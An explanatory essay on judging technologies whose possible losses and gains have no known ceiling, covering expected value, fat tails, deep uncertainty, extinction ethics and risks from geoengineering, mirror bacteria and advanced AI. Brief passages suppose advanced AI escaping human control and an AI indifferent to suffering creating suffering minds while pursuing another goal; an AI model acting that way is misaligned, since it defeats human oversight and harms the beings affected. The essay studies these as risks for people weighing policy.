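# Bounded and unbounded risks: judging technologies whose gains and losses have no known limit

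## Bounded, unbounded and two-sided risks

A risk is *bounded* if someone can state in advance, with confidence, the largest possible loss and the largest possible gain. It is *unbounded* if nobody can do this for the loss, the gain or both. The usual way to judge a risk is to multiply the size of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, which requires a size for every outcome. Insurers can generally find those sizes, but people who must decide whether to build, permit or ban certain new technologies often cannot.

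For example, an insurer might consider covering a company's fleet of 1,000 cars, each worth $20,000, against damage and theft. In the worst possible year, the company loses every car and the insurer pays $20 million. Such a year is extremely unlikely, but the insurer knows the figure before it signs and can hold reserves to match. It also knows the most it can gain, which is the whole premium in a year with no claims.

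Suppose a government must decide whether to allow the release of a technology that might end most diseases and might also end civilisation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to a Canadian parliamentary committee in similar terms. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that AI researchers disagree among themselves, that some scenarios are "incredibly, fantastically good" and others terrible, and that people talk about human extinction and many things in between. The government has no figure comparable to the insurer's $20 million. The worst outcome might be an *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The value of the best outcome would depend on how many people enjoyed it and for how long. A risk like this, with no statable limit on either the loss or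 the gain, is a *two-sided risk*.

Since the loss and the gain can each have a known limit or lack one, there are four combinations.

| | Gain bounded | Gain unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss bounded** | Insuring a car fleet against damage and theft | Buying a share for cash |
| **Loss unbounded** | Selling a share short | Releasing advanced AI |

A person who pays cash for a share can lose no more than the purchase price, but the possible gain has no limit. A short seller borrows a share, sells it and must later buy it back. She can gain no more than the sale price, but her possible loss has no limit, because the same price rise that benefits the buyer makes the share more expensive to buy back.

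A risk's *ceiling*, the largest loss or gain it can produce, depends on who bears the risk. Under limited liability, for example, shareholders can lose only the money they have put into a company. The economist Frank Knight wrote in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that this rule, taken by itself, merely moves any further losses from the owners to the creditors. The owners of a technology company may likewise face a firm ceiling on their losses while the public faces none.

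### Two meanings of "no limit"

In mathematics, a quantity is unbounded above if, for any number, it has some chance of exceeding that number. A quantity can be unbounded in this sense without being dangerous. For example, if you toss a fair coin until it lands heads, the number of tosses has no upper limit, because a run of tails can always continue, but the average is two.

A risk is practically unbounded when its possible gains or losses may have a limit but nobody can say what it is. A disaster tomorrow could kill at most everyone alive. If the loss also includes the generations who would otherwise have been born, the total depends on how long humanity would have lasted and how far it would have spread. That total is presumably finite, but nobody knows how large it is.

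Unbounded risks matter even if nothing in human affairs is infinite. Infinite loss is only a special case, since a loss can be finite and still have no known limit. A government that knows only that a loss is finite knows almost nothing about whether to accept it. Because this practical kind of unboundedness depends on knowledge, research may change a risk's category without any change in the technology, either by establishing a limit or by showing that a limit people had relied on never existed.

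A bounded risk can still be large. Something that could kill everyone now alive, but do no other harm, has a ceiling of about eight billion deaths.

### Expected value and utility

A *probability* is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain) for how likely an outcome is. The *expected value* of a risk is the sum of all its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the insurer's records show that in a given year 90 per cent of cars come to no harm, 9 per cent need a repair costing $2,000, and 1 per cent are total losses. For one car the calculation has three lines:

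- No damage: 0.90 × $0 = $0
- Repair: 0.09 × $2,000 = $180
- Total loss: 0.01 × $20,000 = $200

The expected loss is $380 a car, or $380,000 for the fleet, about a fiftieth of the ceiling. In most years the actual bill will be fairly close to that, because with 1,000 cars the good and bad luck of individual drivers largely cancel out. Knight called this "consolidation" and saw it as the principle of all insurance, in which the insured accepts a small, certain charge in place of a large, possible loss.

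If a possible loss has no known limit, the expected loss cannot be calculated. A 1 per cent chance of a loss *L* adds 0.01 × *L* to the total, so if nobody can put an upper limit on *L*, nobody can put one on the total. A smaller probability helps only if *L* does not grow in proportion. In a two-sided risk, the gains have no known limit either, so the decision-maker has to subtract one unknown from another.

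Money lost is also a poor measure of harm done. Losing a car may ruin its driver but would barely affect an insurer. Economists therefore assign each outcome a *utility*, a number for how good it is, as distinct from its size in money or lives. Suppose a driver owns $25,000, including the $20,000 car, and her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth. This is a common textbook assumption, under which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. A 1 per cent chance of losing the car changes her expected utility by 0.01 × ln(5,000 ÷ 25,000), or about −0.016. Losing about $399 for certain would have the same effect. Her expected loss is only $200, so she benefits from insuring the car at any price up to about twice that amount.

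On the logarithmic scale, utility keeps rising as wealth increases, but ever more slowly. On a scale of *bounded utility*, the utility of an outcome never exceeds a fixed number. The choice of scale makes little difference for a fleet of cars, but it matters a great deal when gains have no known limit, because a person with bounded utility can face an open-ended gain in money or lives and still put a maximum on its value.

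### Thin and fat tails

The *tail* of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. A tail is *fat* if extreme outcomes become rarer more slowly than exponentially as their size increases, and *thin* otherwise. Some researchers use "fat tail" only for a narrower class of distributions. The table below compares two invented distributions of a yearly loss. In the thin-tailed one, the probability halves with every extra million dollars of loss, while in the fat-tailed one it falls to an eighth each time the loss doubles.

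| Chance that the loss exceeds | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $20 million | about 1 in a million | 1 in 8,000 |
| $40 million | about 1 in a trillion | 1 in 64,000 |

The two distributions are nearly indistinguishable at $10 million but differ by a factor of about 17 million at $40 million. An insurer with fifty years of records would probably have seen no loss above $10 million under either distribution, so it could learn little from those records about the probability of losses large enough to bankrupt it.

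Extreme total losses are more likely when individual losses tend to happen together. Knight noticed this in fire insurance, where fires tend to spread and so claims come in groups. Similarly, a hailstorm can damage a whole fleet of cars if they share one car park.

Whether a loss has a maximum is a separate question from how fat its tail is. A fire insurance policy with a maximum payout caps the insurer's loss, though the tail below that cap may be fat, while the number of coin tosses needed to get heads has no maximum but a thin tail. The hard case is a fat tail with no known maximum, because the expected loss may not be finite. The economist Martin Weitzman developed this possibility into a theorem about climate policy.

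### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The discussion so far has assumed that the probabilities are known. Rakow (2023) notes in *Risk, uncertainty and prophet* that people commonly credit Knight with distinguishing decisions under "risk", where the chances are known, from decisions under "uncertainty", where nobody can measure them. For Knight, risk in the narrow sense means knowing how outcomes are distributed over a class of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics. Under uncertainty this distribution is unknown, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such class.

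Knight did not think the line was sharp. He put life insurance close to the mathematical ideal. Fire insurers had to sort buildings into thousands of classes and still relied a good deal on judgment. He placed the underwriters at Lloyd's of London at the far end, since they would insure businesses against the postponement of a coronation on what he called "almost pure guesswork". He observed that even their premiums cover the losses if the underwriters are cautious and competent, because their errors on unrelated ventures offset one another.

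That observation gives some comfort to anyone who must put a number on an unprecedented event, but only if there are many ventures and the bad ones can be survived. Knight found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any single decision as wholly isolated, unless that person's whole fortune or life was at stake. A technology that could end civilisation falls under this exception, because after the worst outcome there would be no later ventures to make up the loss.

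Knight's distinction concerns probabilities, while the distinction between bounded and unbounded risks concerns the size of outcomes. A risk can have uncertain probabilities, unbounded outcomes, or both. The coronation policy has a payout fixed by contract, but its probability is mostly guesswork. A game whose prize doubles with every toss until the coin lands heads has exactly known odds but no largest prize. Advanced AI has both uncertain probabilities and outcomes with no known limit.

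Even an unmeasurable probability assumes some agreement about what the possible outcomes are and which of them are good. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research organisation RAND, drop that assumption too. They define *deep uncertainty* as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

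1. the right model of how the main driving forces affect one another;
2. the probabilities to put on the model's key variables;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

People can disagree on all of these points about a single technology. Two analysts may hold different theories of whether people could keep control of a very capable AI system. Others may share a theory but assign very different probabilities to failure. People who agree on both may still disagree about how many future lives would justify delaying a cure for patients alive now. Because the definition uses the phrase "cannot agree", a decision is deeply uncertain even when every party feels quite certain, if they are certain of different things. Lempert and colleagues had in mind policies that reach decades ahead, where the most important forces may be hard to imagine from today's experience.

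Deep uncertainty goes beyond the ordinary shortcomings of evidence. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) lists three of these shortcomings: information may be incomplete, imprecise or from an unreliable source. More data, better instruments and better witnesses will often reduce such problems, though Pilditch warns that they compound one another and that on some decisions no one can resolve them. Uncertainty about advanced AI is severe for several reasons. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points to the lack of historical data and to the way developers make these systems. Developers fit billions of internal values to data instead of assembling parts whose function they understand, so they have no complete blueprint from which to predict what a system will do.

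### Whether a gain counts as a risk

The phrase "two-sided risk" will sound odd to anyone who uses "risk" to mean the chance of something bad. Specialists disagree about whether the word also covers good outcomes. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international standard ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what one expected, and a note to the definition adds that it can be positive, negative or both. By this definition, an unexpectedly good harvest is part of a farmer's risk.

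Safety engineers usually count only harm. Touzet and colleagues report that many product-safety standards go back to a guide, ISO/IEC Guide 51, that defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Union's AI Act defines risk in nearly the same words, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. Not everyone who works on safety uses this definition, though. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, gives the ISO 31000 definition under the heading of safety culture. In the United States, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI guidance, allows for positive as well as negative consequences, while granting that risk management generally deals with the negative ones. An earlier NIST concept paper for that guidance presented the broader definition as a deliberate choice.

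Touzet and colleagues prefer the harm-only definition for advanced AI. They note that many experts object to counting good surprises as risk, and that ISO 31000 is mainly about how an organisation manages its own affairs, while AI can harm people outside the organisation that makes it. The second reason seems stronger, because objectives always belong to someone, and a company that weighs its own gains against its own losses can leave out most of what the public stands to lose.

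A regulator who uses a harm-only definition and leaves gains out of the risk assessment must still consider them when deciding whether the harm is worth accepting, and if the gains are open-ended, they will be just as hard to handle at that stage. The wider ISO sense at least covers both harms and gains, which is why "two-sided risk" relies on it. ISO's wording has its own weakness in these cases, since a deviation from the expected presupposes that somebody has an expectation. The definition may change, as by June 2026 ISO had closed comments on a committee draft of a new edition. In a planning document for its risk standards, ISO also names massive technological change as one source of "unquantifiable uncertainties" that no single organisation can manage with a linear approach.

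### The questions to answer, and their order

The order of questions matters when judging a technology of this kind, because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary. If both the loss and the gain turn out to have limits, and the probabilities are known reasonably well, the expected-value calculation insurers use is enough.

1. Does the loss have a ceiling, and does the gain? The answer should specify whose loss or gain it is, and whether the unit is money, lives or utility.
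2. If the loss has no known ceiling, can anyone still estimate the expected loss, and how far does the estimate depend on the tail?
3. If the gain is open-ended too, how should it count against the loss?
4. If expected value does not settle the matter, which other rule should decide?
5. Is there an *expert consensus*, meaning broad agreement among people with relevant knowledge, as measured by surveys, reviews or official assessments? If there is none, what can a decision-maker learn from the disagreement?
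6. How will the public and governments act in the meantime? Whoever judges the technology rarely decides alone, and a sound decision that voters reject or officials cannot enforce may protect nobody.

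## Deciding whether a loss or a gain has a ceiling

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) measure the total harm from an event by adding up the level of destruction over time. A loss therefore has a ceiling if someone can state a limit for both the extent of the damage and its duration. The paper's conclusion about genetically modified crops is controversial, but its questions about how harm spreads and whether anyone can undo it are useful for other technologies.

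### Tests for a loss

A loss passes one of these tests if the answer supports a ceiling.

| Test | What counts as a pass | Everyday illustration |
|---|---|---|
| How much of what people value could the harm reach? | Someone can list everything within reach and put a value on it | A car thief can take the car and whatever is in it |
| Does the harm spread or copy itself? | Each case causes less than one further case on average, or a barrier stops it | Spilled paint ruins one carpet, but bedbugs can infest a block of flats |
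| Can one cause strike everywhere at once? | The things at risk fail for unrelated reasons | One leaked password opens every account that shares it |
| Can people stop and reverse the harm? | They can notice it, halt it and repair it at a known cost | A bad haircut grows out |
| Does a physical law set a limit? | The law limits the loss itself, at a level low enough to plan for | No adult weighs as much as ten average adults |

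People often leave things out when they list what is at risk. Taleb writes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that a person's own death is not the worst case, since it would be worse if family, friends and pets also died, and worse still if the whole ecosystem did. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom grades risks by scope, from one person to all future generations, and by severity, from imperceptible to crushing. He classes a stolen car as personal and endurable, and a fatal crash as personal and crushing. What is at risk in both cases is fairly easy to list because the scope is narrow.

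Suppose each infested flat passes bedbugs on to *r* others, on average. The expected total number of infested flats, including the first, is 1 + *r* + *r*² and so on, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below one. The total is two flats when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is one or more, the sum has no limit, and only a barrier such as the edge of the building can limit the spread. Taleb and colleagues point out that oceans, mountains and deserts keep most natural disturbances local. Even forest fires, among the largest spreading events that people commonly see, are small on a global scale. Modern transport has weakened these barriers for diseases and invasive species.

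The same formula applies to warming that causes further warming. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts from the 1.2°C of warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause without any feedback. With a feedback of strength *g*, the warming is 1.2/(1 − *g*). If *g* is 0.88, an extreme value to which he gave a probability of roughly 1 per cent, the warming is 10°C. He then added 0.067 to *g*, one estimate of the effect of gases that heat releases from permafrost and other soils, which raises the warming to 22.6°C. Weitzman called his numbers crude, but self-feeding harm is hard to bound because a small error in *g* produces a very large error in the outcome when *g* is close to one.

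Harm can also reach everything without spreading, if everything has the same weakness. Suppose each of ten farms has a 1 per cent chance of losing its crop this year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10²⁰. If all ten grow the same variety, and a blight that destroys it arrives once in a thousand years, the chance is at least 1 in 1,000. Taleb and colleagues give the nineteenth-century potato famine as an example. One remedy they discuss is to divide exposure equally among *n* unrelated sources of risk, so that a single failure destroys only 1/*n* of the total. Independence makes the loss of all ten crops too unlikely to plan for, but it does not lower the ceiling, because all ten farms could still fail by coincidence.

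Many irreversible losses are bounded. The owner of a smashed cup, for example, knows what it cost. An irreversible loss has no known ceiling only when the thing destroyed would have kept producing value for an unknown length of time. Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear energy because they consider the harm local and extensively studied, even though some nuclear waste remains dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. To pass the test for reversibility, a harm must also leave people able to act once it has begun, which it doesn't if it destroys their means of responding.

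A physical limit puts a ceiling on a loss only if it applies to the loss itself. A tank of petrol contains a fixed amount of energy, but the fire it starts may burn down a town. Taleb and colleagues contrast body weight, which biology limits, with wealth, where one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined.

### Tests for a gain

The tests for a gain use "pass" in the same sense, so a technology that passes has a ceiling on its benefits.

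| Test | What counts as a pass | Everyday illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Does the benefit feed its own growth? | People use it up, or a known shortage stops the growth | A loaf feeds a family once, but a sourdough starter grows for as long as the baker has flour |
| Does it come as consumption or as years of life? | It comes as consumption, and the value of having more levels off | A tenth bowl of blueberries is worth less than the first |
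| Does it reach future generations? | It wears out, or someone else would soon have supplied it | A holiday benefits the people who take it, but a recipe can outlive the cook |

Benefits that feed their own growth can become enormous, but no physical process can sustain compound growth for ever. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, calculate that an economy growing at 2 per cent a year would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size after 100,000 years. Nothing travels faster than light, so the matter within reach grows at most with the cube of the time elapsed, and compound growth eventually overtakes that. Even if people made up the entire mass of the Milky Way and each produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year, growth over the period would average about 0.3 per cent a year. Some economic models reach infinity on a particular date because knowledge in the model speeds up its own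 production too strongly. Sandberg and Manheim quote one interpretation, that such a date indicates a coming change of regime, since real quantities do not become infinite.

The utility of consumption may have a ceiling even if consumption itself has none. Suppose a person's utility is 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is her consumption as a multiple of today's. Doubling her consumption raises her utility from 0 to 0.5. Multiplying it by a million raises her utility to just under its ceiling of 1, so all the growth after the first doubling is worth less than that doubling. The logarithmic scale used for the car owner has no ceiling, so whether a gain in consumption passes the test depends on how fast the value of additional consumption declines.

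As societies grow richer, extra consumption rapidly loses value while extra years of life remain valuable. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites work by the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones on this contrast, which Jones later built into calculations about AI. Bostrom supposes that very advanced AI could lead to therapies that keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. Average remaining life would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. This is an estimate for one level of medicine, not a ceiling, since halving the yearly risk would double the average.

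A lasting benefit can reach everyone born later, so its total depends on how long humanity survives. But the gain from developing the technology now may be much smaller. If someone else would have found a cure ten years later, finding it today adds only ten years of use, however long people go on using it. If nobody else would have found it, the gain can be open-ended. In arguing for precaution against ruin, Taleb and colleagues treat permanent harm as infinite and gains as necessarily finite, but their method of adding up effects over time would make a permanent improvement infinite too.

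### Whether extinction is a bounded loss

The size of the loss from human extinction depends on whose lives count. If only people now alive count, the loss is finite and fairly easy to estimate. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts their average remaining life at about 40 years, or about 320 billion years of life for eight billion people. Bostrom adopts this standpoint to see what follows from it. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, the writer of one reply defending it says they would not argue that the standpoint is correct.

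The best argument for it is that nobody is worse off for never having existed. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, discusses the third child she could have had but did not. No such child exists, so it is hard to say who suffered a loss, and considering billions of such cases does not identify anyone who did. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, argues from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, it would end civilisation and rational life, it would cause existing people pain or death, and it would traumatise them. She concludes that only the last two count under contractualism.

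Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption behind this argument, that people who never exist cannot have lost anything. One way to resist it is the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that existing can be good for a person even if it is not better for them than never existing. Parfit also devised the best-known argument for counting future people, which Bostrom's 2013 paper quotes. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may remain habitable for at least another billion.

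Bostrom puts numbers on this, assuming that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. That is about 10¹⁸ years of life, some three million times the total for people now alive, and he calls it his most conservative estimate. His estimate rises to 10³⁴ years if humanity's descendants spread across the reachable universe, and to 10⁵⁴ if most future minds run on computers. All three figures are lower bounds, and the highest is 10³⁶ times the lowest. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's assumption about value must therefore treat extinction as an unbounded loss in the practical sense.

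The expected loss may still be modest if humanity would probably have died out soon anyway. With a constant 20 per cent risk of extinction per century, for example, humanity could expect to last about five centuries. Bostrom's larger totals require the risk to fall to a very low level and stay there.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues that some futures could be worse than extinction. Survival could lead to vast amounts of suffering, particularly if people or machines settle space and multiply the number of minds. An AI system indifferent to suffering might create suffering minds as a by-product of pursuing another goal. Each such scenario may be unlikely, but there are many of them, and ten independent scenarios with a 2 per cent chance each would give about an 18 per cent chance that at least one occurs. The Center accepts that, if both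 count equally, the expected amount of future happiness is greater than the expected amount of suffering. But most of this expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios, so it thinks the median future is less likely to be good on balance. It also grants that some of the processes that create suffering minds might create happy ones. Its argument is strongest for people who think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

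This possibility removes the ceiling even for someone who counts only people now alive, because a technology that can extend life for centuries could also extend suffering for that long. Some views even rank extinction above survival. Roberts describes an antinatalist position on which extinction would be obligatory even if future people would have been happy and made nobody else worse off.

These disagreements are about values, so better forecasts will not settle them. Assessors should state whose lives they count and whether they allow for outcomes worse than death, and they can report the loss on more than one view. Knutsson (2025) observes in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that measures reducing one of these risks may increase another, so the choice of view also affects what people do.

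### The objection that everything is finite

Sandberg and Manheim argue that no outcome is really unbounded, because the world is finite. On current physics, people can reach only a finite amount of matter in a finite time, and anyone who values anything is a physical being. They conclude that the total value a decision can affect must be finite, even for a person who would not give up one life for any number of bananas. Suppose nobody can ever have more than nine of anything. If a blueberry scores 1, a banana 10 and a life 100, no possible pile of these fruits outweighs a life, though every score is finite.

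A commenter on *The Upper Limit of Value*, a forum post about the paper, objects that there is a more than 0.1 per cent chance that physics is wrong in a way that allows infinities, and that any positive chance of an infinite gain has infinite expected value. Sandberg and Manheim concede that they cannot rule this out, but answer that new physics has more often tightened limits than loosened them, and that infinities nobody can influence are irrelevant to decisions. Their answer makes infinite value less plausible but does not reduce its probability to zero.

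For most decisions, though, proof that value is finite would change little, because the limit would be too high to help anyone set a budget or a safety standard. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that a galaxy full of people, each producing $1 million a year, could produce 4 × 10⁵¹ dollars' worth of value over 100,000 years. The world now produces about 10¹⁴ dollars' worth a year.

### Two common mistakes

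The largest loss in a long record may not be the largest possible, though people may treat it that way. If losses in different years are independent and their causes do not change, there is an even chance that the next fifty years will include a worse year than any in the last fifty, because the worst of the hundred years is equally likely to fall in either half. How much worse depends on the tail of the distribution. If the record is $10 million, a loss that breaks it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of exceeding $20 million under the thin-tailed distribution in the earlier table, and a 1 in 8 chance under the fat-tailed one.

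When causes change, the record is an even poorer guide. Economic data from the 1980s onwards were so stable that people called the period "the great moderation". Taleb and colleagues argue that this calm hid the growing dependence of financial firms on one another, which turned local trouble into the global crash of 2008. As for extinction, Bostrom notes that even the world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population. Humanity has survived alongside asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred, but there is no comparable record for new technologies.

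Analysts can also create a ceiling by accident. Weitzman found that when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change compared climate studies in a 2007 report, it adjusted all the results to rule out more than 10°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Even a carefully derived limit may rest on a flawed argument, and Bostrom recommends allowing for this. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of exceeding a limit at 1 in a billion. If the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of exceeding the limit is 1 in 100 if it is flawed, the overall chance is about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the original figure.

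The common mistake with benefits is to assume they have no limit without saying what would make them keep growing. Bostrom's estimates of longer life show how much the gain depends on the mechanism. If therapies kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 1,400. He also considers a gain of only 20 years, which might result if medicine improved but ageing continued. A promise that AI will "cure disease" could refer to either outcome, though the first gain is 68 times the second.

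## Which technologies carry open-ended risk on both sides

The table below applies the tests for a ceiling to ten technologies. People dispute several of the classifications, and the same technology may belong in different groups depending on its use.

| Technology | Loss | Gain | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, dams, power reactors | Bounded | Bounded | The harm does not copy itself, and planners can count the people within reach |
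| Fusion power | Bounded | No known ceiling | The fuel could last for up to billions of years |
| Nuclear arsenals | No known ceiling | Limited | A large war could cause famine worldwide, while the most the weapons can do is prevent other wars |
| Mirror bacteria | No known ceiling | Limited | They might spread beyond recall, and most of the benefits are available without them |
| Stratospheric geoengineering | No known ceiling | No known ceiling | It could prevent extreme warming, or cause a sudden surge of it |
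| Gene drives | Disputed | Disputed | They spread themselves, but only among animals that interbreed |
| Messages to extraterrestrials | No known ceiling | No known ceiling | Nobody knows who might answer |
| Advanced AI | No known ceiling | No known ceiling | It might speed up its own improvement, and people might lose control of it |

### Aircraft, dams and power reactors

A plane crash kills at most the people on board and those it lands on. The largest airliner, the Airbus A380, can carry up to 853 passengers. A design fault can affect every aircraft of the same model, but the deaths come one crash at a time and regulators can ground the model, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. This limit applies only to crashes. Aircraft also carry infections between continents, and an epidemic has no such limit.

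Dam failures can kill far more people. In August 1975 a typhoon in the Chinese province of Henan destroyed the Banqiao dam and dozens of others, and estimates of the deaths range from about 26,000 to more than 200,000. The dams failed together because one storm hit them all. But the water in the reservoirs and the number of people living below them limit the loss, and planners can work out both before they build.

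A power reactor holds a known quantity of radioactive material, which can travel a long way but cannot multiply. The most serious objection to calling a reactor's risk bounded is that the same industry can supply material for nuclear weapons. Counting that as part of the risk would move reactors closer to arsenals in the table.

The gains from all three are mostly travel, water and electricity, which people use up and could often get in other ways.

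### Nuclear arsenals and mirror bacteria

*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) assesses the danger from nuclear weapons, of which about 17,000 existed at the time. Baum considers smoke from burning cities a larger threat than radiation, because the smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Millions or even billions of people could face famine, and he allows that the worst case might include extinction. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had once feared that radiation from a nuclear war would cause human extinction, but Baum thinks that even a war with thousands of weapons would not produce enough of it.

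Supporters of nuclear deterrence would object to the word "limited" in the table, because they credit these weapons with preventing a third world war. That would be an enormous benefit, but its size depends on how destructive such a war would have been without nuclear weapons. The Second World War, the nearest guide, killed the equivalent of roughly 1 per cent of today's world population.

Mirror bacteria do not exist yet. Many molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one. Immune systems and natural predators recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror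 bacterium from spreading among people, animals and plants. The scientists thought such an organism was at least ten years away.

The harm described in the warning meets several of the tests for an unbounded loss. The bacteria would copy themselves, one weakness could affect many species at once, and nobody could collect the bacteria after an escape. Sceptics doubt that they would find enough food outside a laboratory. The known gains are much smaller. Mirror molecules might make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can make many of them without a living mirror cell. Scientists who met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 discussed how much of the research leading towards mirror cells should stop. Agreeing on this is harder because some of that research has other uses.

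### The great downside dilemma

Baum defines a "great downside dilemma" as a choice about whether civilisation should take a risk that will greatly improve the human condition if it succeeds but may destroy civilisation if it fails. He compares it to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but a penniless person with an illness the money could cure might accept. The gain from a risky technology therefore depends on how bad life would be without it.

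Baum's clearest case is stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. At most, it can prevent the harm from global warming, so if that harm has no known limit, as Weitzman argued, neither does the gain. Baum's example of how warming could become extreme is that, under some scenarios, much of the world's land would sometimes exceed a wet-bulb temperature, a measure of combined heat and humidity, of 35°C. Above that limit, people cannot cool themselves by sweating and die unless they find air conditioning. However, geoengineering would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic, and it would change regional rainfall.

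The particles also fall out of the atmosphere, so somebody must keep replacing them. Baum estimates they would last about five or ten years, though the cooling from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo faded in two or three. If the injections stopped, temperatures would rise quickly towards the level expected without them, and farmers might not know which crops to plant. A competent government would have strong reason to continue, but a war or pandemic might make this impossible, and the rapid warming would then hit people who were already struggling to survive. Baum thinks this double catastrophe could even cause human extinction.

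Baum considers it fairly likely over the centuries that warming may last, citing a risk analysis that puts the chance of nuclear war at 0.1 to 1 per cent a year. Over 300 years, those rates give a chance of 26 to 95 per cent. He calls nuclear war "virtually certain" over hundreds or thousands of years, which is true within hundreds of years at the higher rate but takes thousands at the lower one. This classification also depends on whether a war would stop every country from continuing the injections. Baum found no good answer to whether anyone should use the technology, and thought in 2014 that warming was not yet bad enough to justify it.

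Gene drives fit the category less well. A gene normally passes to half of an animal's offspring, but a gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. Suppose 1 per cent of the copies of a gene in a well-mixed population carry a perfect drive that does its carriers no harm. The share without the drive is squared each generation, so it falls from 99 per cent to 0.6 per cent after nine generations. Mosquitoes could produce nine generations in less than a year. Biologists hope to use drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year.

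A gene drive spreads only through breeding, which keeps it largely within one species and gives people some time to respond. But it can cross borders without anyone's consent, and nobody can fully predict the effect of removing a species. In 2016 more than 160 campaign groups called for a moratorium. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences found that year that there was too little evidence to support a release, but backed laboratory research and carefully controlled field trials. The gain is open-ended only if nothing else would have eliminated malaria soon.

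Baum's other early example is sending messages to extraterrestrials. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send one towards stars 25,000 light years away, so no reply can arrive for about 50,000 years. Some people expect extraterrestrials to share their knowledge, while others expect them to enslave or kill us. Nobody has evidence that would limit either outcome. But a message adds danger only if it is easier to detect than the signals Earth already leaks. Baum worked on a risk analysis for Lone Signal, a messaging project that helped fund his work. The analysis found no significant risk because the transmitter was no stronger than the background from radio and television. The dilemma therefore applies to powerful transmissions, and Baum notes that a proposal to hold off on those is controversial.

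### Large gains without the dilemma

Some technologies offer open-ended gains without open-ended losses. Baum's examples are sustainable design, fusion power and space colonisation. Sustainable design, which ranges from bicycles to solar panels, reduces environmental damage and often saves money or improves health.

Fusion power could supply abundant energy for thousands to billions of years, depending on the plant's design, and might produce no significant radioactive waste. Baum expects it to pose less risk of spreading nuclear weapons than today's reactors. The main danger is that the money spent on it is wasted. When he wrote, the leading American fusion experiment used about a hundred times more energy than it generated. In 2022 the same laboratory got more energy out of the fuel than its lasers put in, but still far less than the lasers drew from the grid.

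Space colonisation is the most doubtful of his examples. Baum sees relatively little risk in it and enormous benefits, including the survival of humanity if a catastrophe destroyed life on Earth, but considers it too expensive for now. People who accept the Center on Long-Term Risk's argument about astronomical suffering should treat space colonisation as a two-sided risk, because settling space could multiply the number of minds that suffer.

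### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. It cannot put a ball back once it has drawn one.

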